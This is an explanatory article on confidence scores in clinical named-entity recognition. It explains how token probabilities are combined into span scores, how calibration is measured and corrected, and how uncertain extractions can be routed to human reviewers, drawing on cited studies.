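# Uncertainty estimation in clinical named-entity recognition and deferral to human review

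## How does software extract clinical entities, and where do its confidence scores come from?

Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the words in a text that name things of chosen types. In clinical text, these types are drugs, tumours, biomarkers, test results and findings. Doctors write much of what matters about a patient in free text, such as clinic letters, pathology reports and discharge summaries. A database cannot search free text by field, so NER software turns it into structured entries. Most such software can also give each extraction a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the extraction is to be right. A hospital or company can then accept high-scoring extractions without review and defer the rest to a person who checks them against the note.

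Extracted entities have several uses. *BIOPSY* (Chetwani and Mahmmdla, 2025) describes a pipeline that extracts biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological state, such as the protein HER2 in breast cancer) from trial records, papers and notes to support trial recruitment and drug development. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) covers extraction from lung pathology reports, for uses that include cancer registries. *INSIGHT Model*, a screening study for a rare heart disease, ran an entity extractor on the notes of its whole study population and passed the results directly to a predictive model.

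### One sentence through a token classifier

Suppose an oncology note contains the line "Biopsy: invasive carcinoma, ER positive, HER2 3+, possible liver metastasis." The "3+" is the top grade on a staining test for HER2. A token classifier gives each word piece in this line a label, along with a probability for every possible label. The classifier is usually built on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, or on a descendant of BERT with extra training on medical text.

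The software first splits the line into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole and rarer strings break up, so "HER2" might become "HER" and "2", and "3+" might become "3" and "+". The network then turns each piece into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and mixes in information from the pieces on both sides over a dozen or so layers. By the last layer, the vector for "ER" beside "carcinoma" and "positive" differs from the vector for "ER" in "seen in ER overnight". The classifier relies only on that difference to distinguish the estrogen receptor from the emergency room, so it sometimes confuses them.

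A final layer multiplies each vector by learned weights and produces one raw number, a logit, for each label. The labels usually follow the BIO scheme, in which B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a piece inside it, and O marks everything outside. "Invasive" gets B-tumour, "carcinoma" gets I-tumour, and the comma gets O. With three entity types there are seven labels, a B and an I for each type plus one O.

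The B label separates neighbouring entities of the same type, but it can lower a model's score. De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, compared BIO with a simpler scheme that drops the B. On their 500 breast-cancer notes, the model mmBERT-base had an F1 score (defined below) of 0.77 without the B label and 0.66 with it. A likely reason is that the extra label splits already scarce examples into two classes.

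Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a piece with logits z, the probability of label k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Take the piece "3" in "HER2 3+", and consider only the biomarker labels. Logits of 3.40 for I, 2.94 for B and 0 for O give probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. So the classifier puts almost no weight on "3" lying outside a biomarker entity. The doubt is over whether "3+" continues the HER2 entity or starts a new one. Human annotators differ on this too: de Almeida and colleagues' team marked "Her2 3+" as a single entity, while BIOPSY extracts the biomarker and its score in separate steps.

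Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, and they always add up to 1. The formula doesn't take accuracy into account, so labels scored 0.60 may be correct more or less than 60% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between scores and accuracy, and it has to be tested separately on labelled data.

Some extractors work differently. De Almeida and colleagues gave each label its own independent probability, so the probabilities need not add up to 1, and accepted any label above a cutoff. Others add a conditional random field on top of the classifier. This layer scores whole sequences of labels and can rule out an I that directly follows an O.

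Uncertainty about a single piece can also be measured in more than one way. *Focusing on Potential Named Entities During Active Label Acquisition* (2021) lists the top probability, the margin between the two best labels, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads. These measures can rank pieces differently. The piece above (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) has the same top probability as one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Its margin is smaller (0.22 against 0.40), which indicates more uncertainty, but its entropy is lower (0.75 against 0.95), which indicates less.

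### From word pieces to one score per span

Reviewers need one score for the whole span, the run of pieces that makes up the extracted entity, so the software has to combine the probabilities for "HER", "2", "3" and "+". Suppose these four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97, and the threshold for automatic acceptance is 0.80.

| Rule | Score for "HER2 3+" | Outcome at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
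| Product of all pieces | 0.56 | review |
| Minimum | 0.60 | review |
| Mean over the first piece of each word | 0.795 | review |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | accept |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.885 | accept |

The text and the network are the same in every row. The rule alone decides whether anyone looks at the extraction.

The right rule depends on what the score should represent. If it should be the probability that all four labels are correct, it cannot exceed the lowest piece probability, 0.60. It also cannot fall below 1 minus the sum of the four error probabilities, which is 1 − (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.03) = 0.54. Taking the piece probabilities at face value, the score should therefore lie between 0.54 and 0.60, and neither mean is the probability that all four labels are correct.

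The product falls inside the bounds, but it is exact only if errors on neighbouring pieces are independent, which they are not. *Named Entity Sequence Classification* (2017) illustrates this with the sentence "I love San Francisco", where the network computes the probabilities for "San" and "Francisco" from the same context, so they rise and fall together. The objection does not apply to models that generate their labels one token after another, because each probability is already conditional on the tokens before it. *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* (2022) multiplies these conditional probabilities to get the model's own probability for the span.

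The means avoid penalizing an entity for its length. Ten pieces at 0.97 each have a product of 0.74 and a geometric mean of 0.97, so a product rule fills the review queue with long entities, even ones in which no single piece looks doubtful. This is partly justified, because long entities have more places to go wrong. The minimum is a compromise between the product and the means. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) justifies it for spoken words because one low-confidence token may be reason enough to distrust the whole word. GLiNER, the model family that BIOPSY uses for its first step, has a token-level version with much the same effect. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) describes the software as accepting a span only if its start, its end and every position between them clear one threshold.

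In practice, the software often determines this choice. Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, ran a Portuguese clinical model through the standard pipeline of Hugging Face, a widely used code library, in its "simple" grouping mode. That mode averages the piece scores, the most lenient method in the table. For their BERT tagger, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, average only the scores of each word's first piece, so doubt about a second or third piece does not affect the result. They give a whole sentence the lowest score among its entities.

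*Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compared the maximum, mean and median of token scores as span scores on news text and saw no large difference. But its aim was to rank suspicious labels. Rules that rank spans similarly can still give them very different scores, so the choice of rule can affect which spans pass a fixed threshold.

If the software adds up the B and I probabilities for each piece before combining the pieces, the score for "3" rises from 0.60 to 0.98 and the doubt disappears under every rule in the table. The combined score then measures how likely the pieces are to belong to some biomarker mention, but no longer reflects uncertainty about where the mention begins and ends.

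### Counting right and wrong extractions

A false positive is an extracted entity that is not in the reference annotation, and a missed entity is one in the annotation that the software did not extract. Precision is the share of extracted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of reference entities that the software found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a note names ten biomarkers and the software extracts eight, six of them correctly, there are two false positives and four missed entities. Precision is then 0.75 (6/8), recall is 0.60 (6/10) and F1 is 0.67. Micro F1 pools all entities, so common types dominate it, while macro F1 averages the F1 scores of each entity type, so rare types count as much as common ones.

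Recall and precision can differ widely. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open language models to try to reproduce a chart review of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary, scoring conditions per patient instead of spans. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a mean recall of 0.97 and a mean precision of 0.4. A research cohort built from its output would include nearly everyone it should, but most of the patients in it would not belong. Reviewers can remove these false positives by checking the flagged cases. Missed entities are harder to correct because the model extracts nothing for them, so they have no confidence score that could send them to review.

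Whether an extracted entity counts as right also depends on the matching rule. Under exact matching, the boundaries and the type must both agree, and Zheng and colleagues count a wrong boundary twice, as a false positive and as a missed entity. Under relaxed (or overlapping) matching, "HER2" earns credit where the annotators marked "HER2 3+". The gap can be sizeable. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.836 under relaxed matching and 0.764 under exact matching for the same BERT model. For routing, a claim like "scores of 0.9 are right nine times in ten" is therefore incomplete without the matching rule. A registry that only needs to know that HER2 was positive could accept relaxed matching, unless the missing "3+" was the only text showing the positive result.

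### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

The example sentence ends with "possible liver metastasis". The word "possible" expresses the doctor's uncertainty about the patient and does not directly affect the confidence score. A classifier can correctly give 0.99 to the span "liver metastasis" even though the patient may turn out to have none. Software should record this kind of doubt as an attribute of the entity, as the Japanese corpus in Han and colleagues' study does with separate categories for affirmed, negated and suspected findings. Sending every hedged finding to a reviewer would waste the reviewer's time, because the software has correctly extracted what the doctor wrote.

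The other two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, concern the extraction. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity that the text does not resolve. For example, "Mother had breast cancer, HER2 3+" does not specify whose HER2 result this is, and further training will not settle it. Annotation conventions add to this uncertainty. *Specialty-Specific Medical Language Model for Immune-Mediated Diseases* (Kocaman, Pirge and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% agreement between the two doctors who labelled its data, so part of what its evaluation counts as model error is disagreement between experts. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, for instance about a new drug name or one hospital's shorthand, and training on more relevant examples reduces it.

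A single softmax score does not separate the two sources of uncertainty, and measured errors often do not either. One of the language models that Han and colleagues tested found 94% of the values belonging to the patient but 22% of the values belonging to someone or something else. The second category had 63 test examples, compared with 921 for the first, so scarce training data may explain the gap. Annotation rules that are hard to infer from the text may also explain it.

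A reviewer who sees the sentence can often resolve epistemic uncertainty in seconds, while resolving aleatoric uncertainty requires the rest of the chart or a question to the doctor who wrote the note. Epistemic uncertainty is also riskier for automatic routing, because a classifier must divide a total probability of 1 among its labels even when a string is unlike anything in its training data, and it may well give one label 0.99.

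### What happens after the entity: BIOPSY

Extracted entities usually need further processing. In BIOPSY, the NER model marks biomarkers, mutations and drug targets, using context to distinguish them. HER2, for example, is a biomarker in a sentence about prognosis but a drug target in a sentence about trastuzumab, a drug that inhibits it. A second model links each mutation to its biomarker. A third, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, determines whether a trial requires patients who are positive, negative or still to be tested. Negation can make this difficult. "Patients will be excluded if no EGFR sensitizing mutation is found" contains two negations and so admits only EGFR-positive patients. The last step extracts numerical scores and converts them using a table of rules, so a PD-L1 score under 1% becomes "negative".

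Chetwani and Mahmmdla give F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.89 for the separate steps and overall scores of 0.86 in oncology and 0.87 in neuroscience. The oncology score should be treated with caution because the same 5,000 hand-labelled texts appear to have been used both to seed the synthetic training data and to test the system. The neuroscience score is more reliable because the test used 2,000 separate texts. They report no confidence scores and no way to send uncertain cases to a reviewer, so a trial recruiter can't tell from the output whether a patient's HER2 status is wrong. Adding a confidence score to the NER step would only partly help, because it would apply to finding "EGFR" but not to whether the third step had interpreted the negations correctly.

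### Token classifiers against language models

Large language models can also extract entities by generating a list of them, either from a prompt alone or after fine-tuning on labelled examples. With a prompt alone, they usually score lower than smaller models trained for the task. GPT-4o on its own scored 0.73 on BIOPSY's oncology test. On public Portuguese notes, de Almeida and colleagues measured a micro F1 of 0.691 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and 0.765 for mmBERT-base, which runs on a desktop computer. Kocaman and colleagues found a wider gap, with a macro F1 of 0.59 for GPT-5.1, 0.81 for a BERT token classifier and 0.89 for an older recurrent network with clinical word vectors. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical NER software, so the true gap may be smaller than they report. These commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

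Prompted models seem to fall short largely because they don't match local annotation rules. In Han and colleagues' comparison, which used 113 entity types, the best prompted model reached a relaxed F1 of 0.337, and forcing valid output format barely changed most models' scores. Prompting comes much closer to supervised performance when the task is to fill in a field and exact boundaries matter less. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.893, 6.7 points below the best supervised system.

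Studies conflict on whether fine-tuned language models outperform BERT models. In Han and colleagues' tests, all eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models, with relaxed F1 scores of 0.882 to 0.914 against 0.836 and 0.841. Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, also worked on Japanese case reports but found the reverse. A BERT-type model with 125 million parameters scored 0.758, while a fine-tuned language model with 70 billion scored 0.713.

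The output format may account for much of this. Tsukiji and colleagues made the language models copy out each sentence with markers around the entities, and they caution that this may have limited the models' performance. Han and colleagues asked for a plain list instead, but when they capped the output at 900 tokens, the same fine-tuned models' scores fell to between 0.817 and 0.830, below BERT's, because the lists for sentences with many entities were cut off. This explanation is consistent with Elvas and Carvalho's review of 47 studies, which found that BERT-type models usually perform best in clinical NER but that well-adapted language models can outperform them.

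F1 does not capture how the two designs differ in their confidence scores. A token classifier labels words that are in the note and produces a probability for every label on every piece, including the pieces it marks as O. A language model can write an entity that the note does not contain, which happened with 3.6 to 8.2% of the entities from the small model that Zheng and colleagues tested on financial text and tweets. It also assigns probabilities to everything it writes, including brackets and quotation marks, whose probabilities are close to 1 whatever the input. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute a span score from only the tokens in the entity's own text.

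## Do the scores match how often the model is right, and can they be corrected?

If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the extractions it scores at 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores rank correct extractions above incorrect ones, regardless of their absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct extraction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

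A model can be well calibrated but unable to separate its errors from its correct extractions, or the reverse. Suppose classifiers A and B each extract ten biomarkers and get eight right. Classifier A scores all ten at 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its extractions are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a reviewer can't tell from the scores which two to check. Classifier B scores its eight correct extractions at 0.99 and its two errors at 0.98. It is badly overconfident, but a review threshold of 0.985 would flag both errors and none of the correct extractions.

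Routing extractions to human review requires both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination limits how many errors a reviewer can catch by checking only the lowest-scoring extractions, such as the bottom tenth. Calibrated scores let a hospital estimate how many errors remain among the extractions it accepts. If 1,000 accepted extractions have a mean score of 0.96 and the scores are calibrated, about 40 of them are wrong. Classifier B's scores would give an estimated error rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 20%.

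### Measuring the mismatch

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, an evaluator sorts labelled extractions into groups by score and compares the two figures within each group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of extractions in group b, n is the total, acc(b) is the share of the group that is right, and conf(b) is its mean score. Take 20 extractions in three groups:

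| Scores | Extractions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.98 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The ECE is (10/20 × 0.18) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.04) = 0.10. This average doesn't show the large gap in the top group, which matters most for routing because a hospital would accept those extractions without review. Their error rate is 20%, not the 2% implied by their scores. ECE also does not account for the direction of each gap, so slight underconfidence in the bottom group adds to the total just as overconfidence would. The result depends on the grouping too. With all 20 extractions in a single group, the mean confidence is 0.83, the accuracy is 0.75 and the ECE falls to 0.08. ECE figures from studies that group differently are therefore hard to compare.

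The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence score and y_i is 1 for a correct extraction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong extraction with a score of 0.98 adds 0.96 to the sum, while a wrong one at 0.56 adds only 0.31.

Classifier A has a Brier score of 0.16 and classifier B has 0.19, so B does worse on this measure despite its perfect ranking. But mapping B's two scores to 1 and 0 would lower its Brier score to 0, which A could never reach because it gives every prediction the same score. The Brier score also drops when a model makes fewer mistakes, so an improvement doesn't show that the confidence scores got better.

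### Why token-level figures look too good

Most word pieces in a note lie outside any entity, and a classifier correctly labels nearly all of them O with a score close to 1. Suppose a set of notes has 1,000 pieces. The classifier correctly labels 950 of them O, with a mean confidence of 0.999. The other 50 belong to extracted entities, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE over all pieces is (0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.25) = 0.013. The ECE is this low even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 25 percentage points on the entities, which are what reviewers would be sent.

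An evaluator should therefore score the predicted spans. Jagannatha and Yu (2020) give a general method for this in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*. They treat each predicted span as an event, which is true if the reference labels contain that span, and calibrate its probability.

Results depend heavily on whether the scores are for words, spans or whole sentences. A BERT model that labels parts of speech got more than 97% of single words right but only 60% of whole sentences, and its uncorrected whole-sentence scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 35%. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*, also evaluate predicted spans, scoring each span by the product of its piece probabilities. Neither approach covers missed entities, which have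 no scores to calibrate.

### Why most scores crowd near 1

*Large-scale application of named entity recognition to biomedicine and epidemiology* (Raza, Reji and colleagues, 2022) describes a small BERT-type model trained on published case reports and released as a free software package called BioEN. The paper lists the model's scores for 30 entities from a COVID-19 case report. Of these scores, 24 are above 0.99, including 19 above 0.999. If the scores were calibrated, the 30 extractions would contain 0.76 errors on average.

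Several of the extractions look doubtful. BioEN labels "general condition" as a diagnostic procedure, with a score of 0.9999. It gives the same score to "experienced dyspnoea recurred and rapidly increased" as a single symptom, and also lists "dyspnoea" and "recurred" as separate symptoms. "Lung", which it labels as a body structure, gets only 0.981. Raza and colleagues report that two experts validated the predictions, so some of these may count as correct under the annotation rules or a lenient reading. One short passage is also too little to measure calibration. But the model's precision on its own test data was 92%, which suggests that scores mostly above 0.99 are too high.

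Scores cluster near 1 partly because the softmax formula uses an exponential. With three labels, a logit that exceeds the other two by 5 gives a probability of 0.987, a lead of 7 gives 0.998, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9999. Training widens these leads, even on examples the network already labels correctly, because the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability and keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 1. By the end of training, most familiar pieces have scores within a percentage point of 1, and doubtful ones may score only slightly lower.

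This explains high scores on familiar text, where most of them are deserved. High scores on unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, which Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, studied in image classifiers. They describe three ways in which softmax confidence can fail:

- **Saturation:** the top probability rounds to exactly 1, so the software can no longer rank the inputs that reach it. BioEN's score for "COVID-19" is 1.000000.
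- **Extrapolation:** the network places an unfamiliar input further from the boundary between labels than most of its training examples, so the input gets a higher score than familiar ones do.
- **Feature overlap:** the network turns two different inputs into nearly the same final-layer vector. The softmax then gives them nearly the same probabilities, and no other calculation on that vector can separate them either.

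To measure how much each failure matters, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on one of five image collections, such as handwritten digits or photographs of clothing. They then mixed in images from the other four and tested how well low confidence identified them. The average AUROC was 88.4%. Of the 11.6 points needed to reach a perfect score, they attributed none to saturation, 4.2 to extrapolation and 7.4 to feature overlap. The extrapolation figure includes the effect of ambiguous training examples, which rightly get low confidence and so make unfamiliar images harder to identify.

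An AUROC of 88.4% is also better than softmax's reputation suggests. Pearce and colleagues explain that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar input usually has few of these features, so its final-layer vector is short, the logits are close together and the confidence falls. Networks pretrained on a large general image collection did better still, averaging an AUROC of 99.5% with almost no feature overlap.

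It is encouraging that BERT models also have large-scale prior training, but the networks in these tests had to tell satellite images from pets, which differ far more than two senses of "ER" in oncology notes. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data, and their results don't cover calibration. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) takes the findings as support for softmax only where the data contain little ambiguity and the stakes are low, neither of which is true of clinical notes.

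### Rescaling the scores

The cheapest corrections leave the network alone and adjust its output. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For a piece with logits of 7, 0 and 0, the top label has a probability of 0.998 at T = 1 and 0.943 at T = 2. An engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled text that the model did not train on. The top label is the same at every temperature, so the extracted entities don't change. Temperature scaling adds little computing time. In Hashimoto and colleagues' timing test, one run took 15.5 seconds with it and 14.9 without.

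Platt scaling works on the finished span score. It needs a set of extractions that people have marked as right or wrong, and it fits an S-shaped curve to them:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the raw score, often expressed as log-odds, q is the corrected score, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. For example, when s is in log-odds form, with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a raw score of 0.998 becomes 0.89 and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.52.

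*Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) lists isotonic regression among the established calibration methods. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, without assuming an S-shape. Where a higher-scoring group is less accurate than its lower-scoring neighbour, the method merges the two. If equal-sized groups at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 have accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90, the first two become a single step at 0.65. The staircase can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more labelled extractions than Platt scaling does, because with only a few dozen the steps mostly follow noise.

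Once fitted, both methods need very little computation. Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking of extractions or the AUROC. Any threshold on the corrected scores accepts the same extractions as some threshold on the raw scores, and a reviewer who checks the 100 lowest-scoring extractions sees the same 100 before and after correction. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two extractions either, but it creates ties by giving all extractions within a step the same score.

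Suppose ten extractions all have a raw score of 0.99 and eight are right. A good correction gives all ten a score of 0.80, which matches the share that are right, and a hospital might reasonably decide to review the whole group because of it. But the correction can't separate the two errors from the eight correct extractions, because its only input is the raw score, which is the same for all ten.

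Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it acts on the logits of each piece, so it can change the order of the pieces. For example, in a model with seven labels, the top logit for one piece might exceed the second by 3 and the rest by much more, which gives the top label a probability of 0.95. For another piece, the top logit might exceed all six others by 5.5, which gives 0.98. At T = 2 these probabilities become 0.82 and 0.72, so the order reverses. Such reversals depend on how many labels compete for a piece, and there is no general reason to expect them to move errors to the bottom of the ranking.

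All of these corrections also depend on new text resembling the labelled sample. A single correction curve can make some scores worse if the scores are too high on one type of document and too low on another.

### Using more than one prediction

A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information beyond the original score, such as how much several predictions for the same text differ.

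Monte Carlo dropout gets this spread from a single trained network. During training, dropout randomly switches off a share of the network's units at each step, about 10% in BERT. Software normally turns dropout off once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same text M times and averages the results:

p(k) = (1/M) Σ_t p_t(k)

where p_t(k) is the softmax probability of label k on pass t.

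The spread between passes can help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one pass gives "ER" a probability of 0.95 of being a biomarker and another gives 0.05. The average is 0.50, with an entropy of 0.69, just as if both passes had given 0.50. But the mean entropy of the separate passes is 0.20 when they disagree and 0.69 when they both give 0.50. Subtracting this mean from the entropy of the average gives 0.49 in the first case and 0 in the second. The difference measures disagreement between passes, which points to gaps in the model's knowledge. When every pass gives 0.50, ambiguous text is the more likely cause.

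Monte Carlo dropout is slow. In Hashimoto and colleagues' timing test, 20 passes took 271.8 seconds instead of 14.9, about 18 times as long. The benefit is often small. Jiwani and colleagues cite two comparisons on text classification in which Monte Carlo dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but an ordinary softmax was competitive and in some cases better. In their own test on oncology notes, neither Monte Carlo dropout nor temperature scaling helped much with lookalike biomarkers.

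An ensemble replaces the repeated passes with separately trained networks, usually copies of the same design with different random starting points. If three networks give a span scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the ensemble's score is the average, 0.78, and the disagreement is a reason to review the span. Hashimoto and colleagues note that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout calibrate well in many settings but are harder to use because they require repeated predictions. Five networks take five times the computing to train and run. Networks trained on the same labelled notes also tend to make the same mistakes, and disagreement can't reveal the mistakes they share.

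Evidential methods try to get similar information from a single pass. The network produces an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K labels instead of a probability. With S = Σ_j (e_j + 1), the probability of label k is (e_k + 1)/S and the overall uncertainty is K/S. For three labels:

| Evidence | Top probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
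| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A softmax layer would give the last two rows the same output, while the evidential version separates conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Running it takes about as much computation as an ordinary classifier, but it requires a new final layer and a different training loss, so a hospital can't add it to a model that is already trained. It also uses the same final-layer vector as softmax. If the network turns an emergency-room "ER" into nearly the same vector as a receptor "ER", the evidential layer will assign high evidence to both.

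### A correction with more inputs, tested on health records

Jagannatha and Yu combined several of these ideas and tested them on clinical NER. Their data came from MADE 1.0, a set of electronic health records labeled with medications, the reasons for prescribing them and adverse effects. The base model was BioBERT, a BERT model trained further on biomedical text. A second, smaller model then predicted whether each extracted span was right. It used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions.

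The trees used the span's mean probability over ten dropout passes, the 10th and 90th percentiles of those passes and the length of the span. They also learned from runner-up spans, taken from the second and third most likely labellings of each text, and used each span's rank among the three as a further input. Jagannatha and Yu ran the same test on news text from CoNLL 2003, a standard NER benchmark. The table gives ECE in percent over 20 score groups:

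| Correction | Health records | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 3.68 |
| Platt scaling | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Platt scaling, runner-up spans added | 2.14 | 16.64 |
| Decision trees, all inputs, runner-up spans added | 2.12 | 1.91 |

The full method cut the error on health records by more than half. Platt scaling did equally well when given the same runner-up spans, so most of the gain came from those spans. On news text, however, adding them made Platt scaling much worse. Jagannatha and Yu suggest that best and runner-up spans can have similar probabilities, so a correction that doesn't use rank can't distinguish them. The decision trees avoided this problem and were the safer choice across both datasets.

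Extra inputs can also change the ranking of candidate spans. In a cricket report, the model proposed both "off-spinner Such" and "Such" as a person's name. Only "Such", the bowler's surname, was correct. The longer span had the higher mean probability (0.901 against 0.890), but its probability varied much more between dropout passes. After correction, "Such" scored slightly higher (0.866 against 0.863). Across the whole health-record test, using the corrected scores to choose among candidate spans raised F1 only from 84.0 to 84.3.

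Jagannatha and Yu also tested whether a correction carries over to new text, using a model that answers questions about medical records. When the correction came from the same source as the test records, the best version reduced ECE from 20.1% to 1.7%. When both the model and its correction came from a different set of records, the best version reduced ECE only from 18.7% to 11.7%, and the scores were still too high.

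### Changing the training instead

Some methods are meant to produce better scores during training, so that there is less to correct afterwards. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. With seven labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.914 instead of 1, so the loss no longer keeps falling as that label's logit grows. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training sentences. For example, it might change "HER2 positive" to "PD-L1 positive" and keep the biomarker label. Neither method changes how long the trained model takes to run.

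Hashimoto and colleagues tested four kinds of augmentation, none of them on clinical text:

- swapping a word for another with the same label
- swapping a whole entity for another of the same type
- swapping words for synonyms
- masking the entities and having a language model fill the gaps, a method called MELM

The experiments used a multilingual transformer with 278 million parameters, trained on six genres of English text. Each result is the average of ten runs with different random starting points. The table shows span-level ECE in percent when the training and test text came from the same genre.

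| Genre | No correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Monte Carlo dropout | MELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 18.9 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Broadcast news | 11.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Magazines | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| Newswire | 11.7 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Telephone conversation | 31.2 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 25.7 |
| Web text | 28.9 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 26.6 |

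MELM had the lowest ECE of these methods in every genre, and its lead over the older methods was statistically significant in four of the six. The largest improvement was 5.5 points, on telephone conversations, where the ECE was still nearly 26%. No method in the table brought the scores close to the true accuracy.

Temperature scaling improved calibration surprisingly little, possibly because Hashimoto and colleagues chose the temperature, T, by the loss on their development data. In a token classifier, that loss covers every word piece, and O (non-entity) labels dominate it. The best T for all the pieces may be a poor choice for entity spans, especially when a span's score is the product of several piece probabilities. For a clinical system, it would make sense to choose T by its effect on span scores.

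Results on unfamiliar genres were mixed. For models trained on telephone conversations and tested on broadcast news, MELM cut ECE from 35.5% to 29.5%. For models trained on broadcast conversations and tested on telephone conversations, it raised ECE from 26.2% to 30.1%. On web text, the broadcast-conversation models had an ECE of about 57% without correction and between 57% and 59% with every method. Hashimoto and colleagues found that the augmented sentences sit close to the original training data in the network's internal representation, so they cover little of the region where web text falls.

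The same experiment also shows that scores can still rank extractions well when they are poorly calibrated. For the uncorrected broadcast-conversation models, ECE rose from 19% on familiar text to 57% on web text, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how the scores rank the extractions, only fell from 94.7% to 93.0%. A threshold chosen on broadcast conversations would have let through far more errors than expected on web text.

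### A model that improved while its confidence stood still

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds confidence into the model's training. The model is Mistral Nemo, an open language model that generates its extractions as text. The task was to find a fixed list of features for each exam case, such as a particular symptom, in notes that medical students wrote during a United States licensing exam.

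The model first learned the extraction task from examples. In a second training phase, the loss penalized extractions that matched the reference poorly but had confidence above a threshold, which rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. A separate penalty for missing features had more weight.

The model was much more accurate after training on 700 notes than with prompting alone. On the larger test set, it produced 311 features that were not in the reference, down from 3,081, and missed 708 features, down from 6,376.

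Abumelha and colleagues tracked calibration on a version trained on 100 notes. Over five passes through the training data, its F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986 while its mean confidence stayed at 0.84. The model had become underconfident, so its ECE worsened from 0.060 to 0.147, although its Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. The final F1 is higher than the 0.952 to 0.973 this version reached on test notes, so the calibration figures may partly reflect notes the model had already seen.

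The better Brier score is weak evidence that the confidence scores are good. If a model gave every feature a score of 0.84, the scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But if that model was right 98.6% of the time, its ECE would be 0.146 and its Brier score would be 0.035, almost exactly the reported values. The comparison is rough because Abumelha and colleagues gave partial credit for near matches, but it suggests that the Brier score improved because the model made fewer mistakes.

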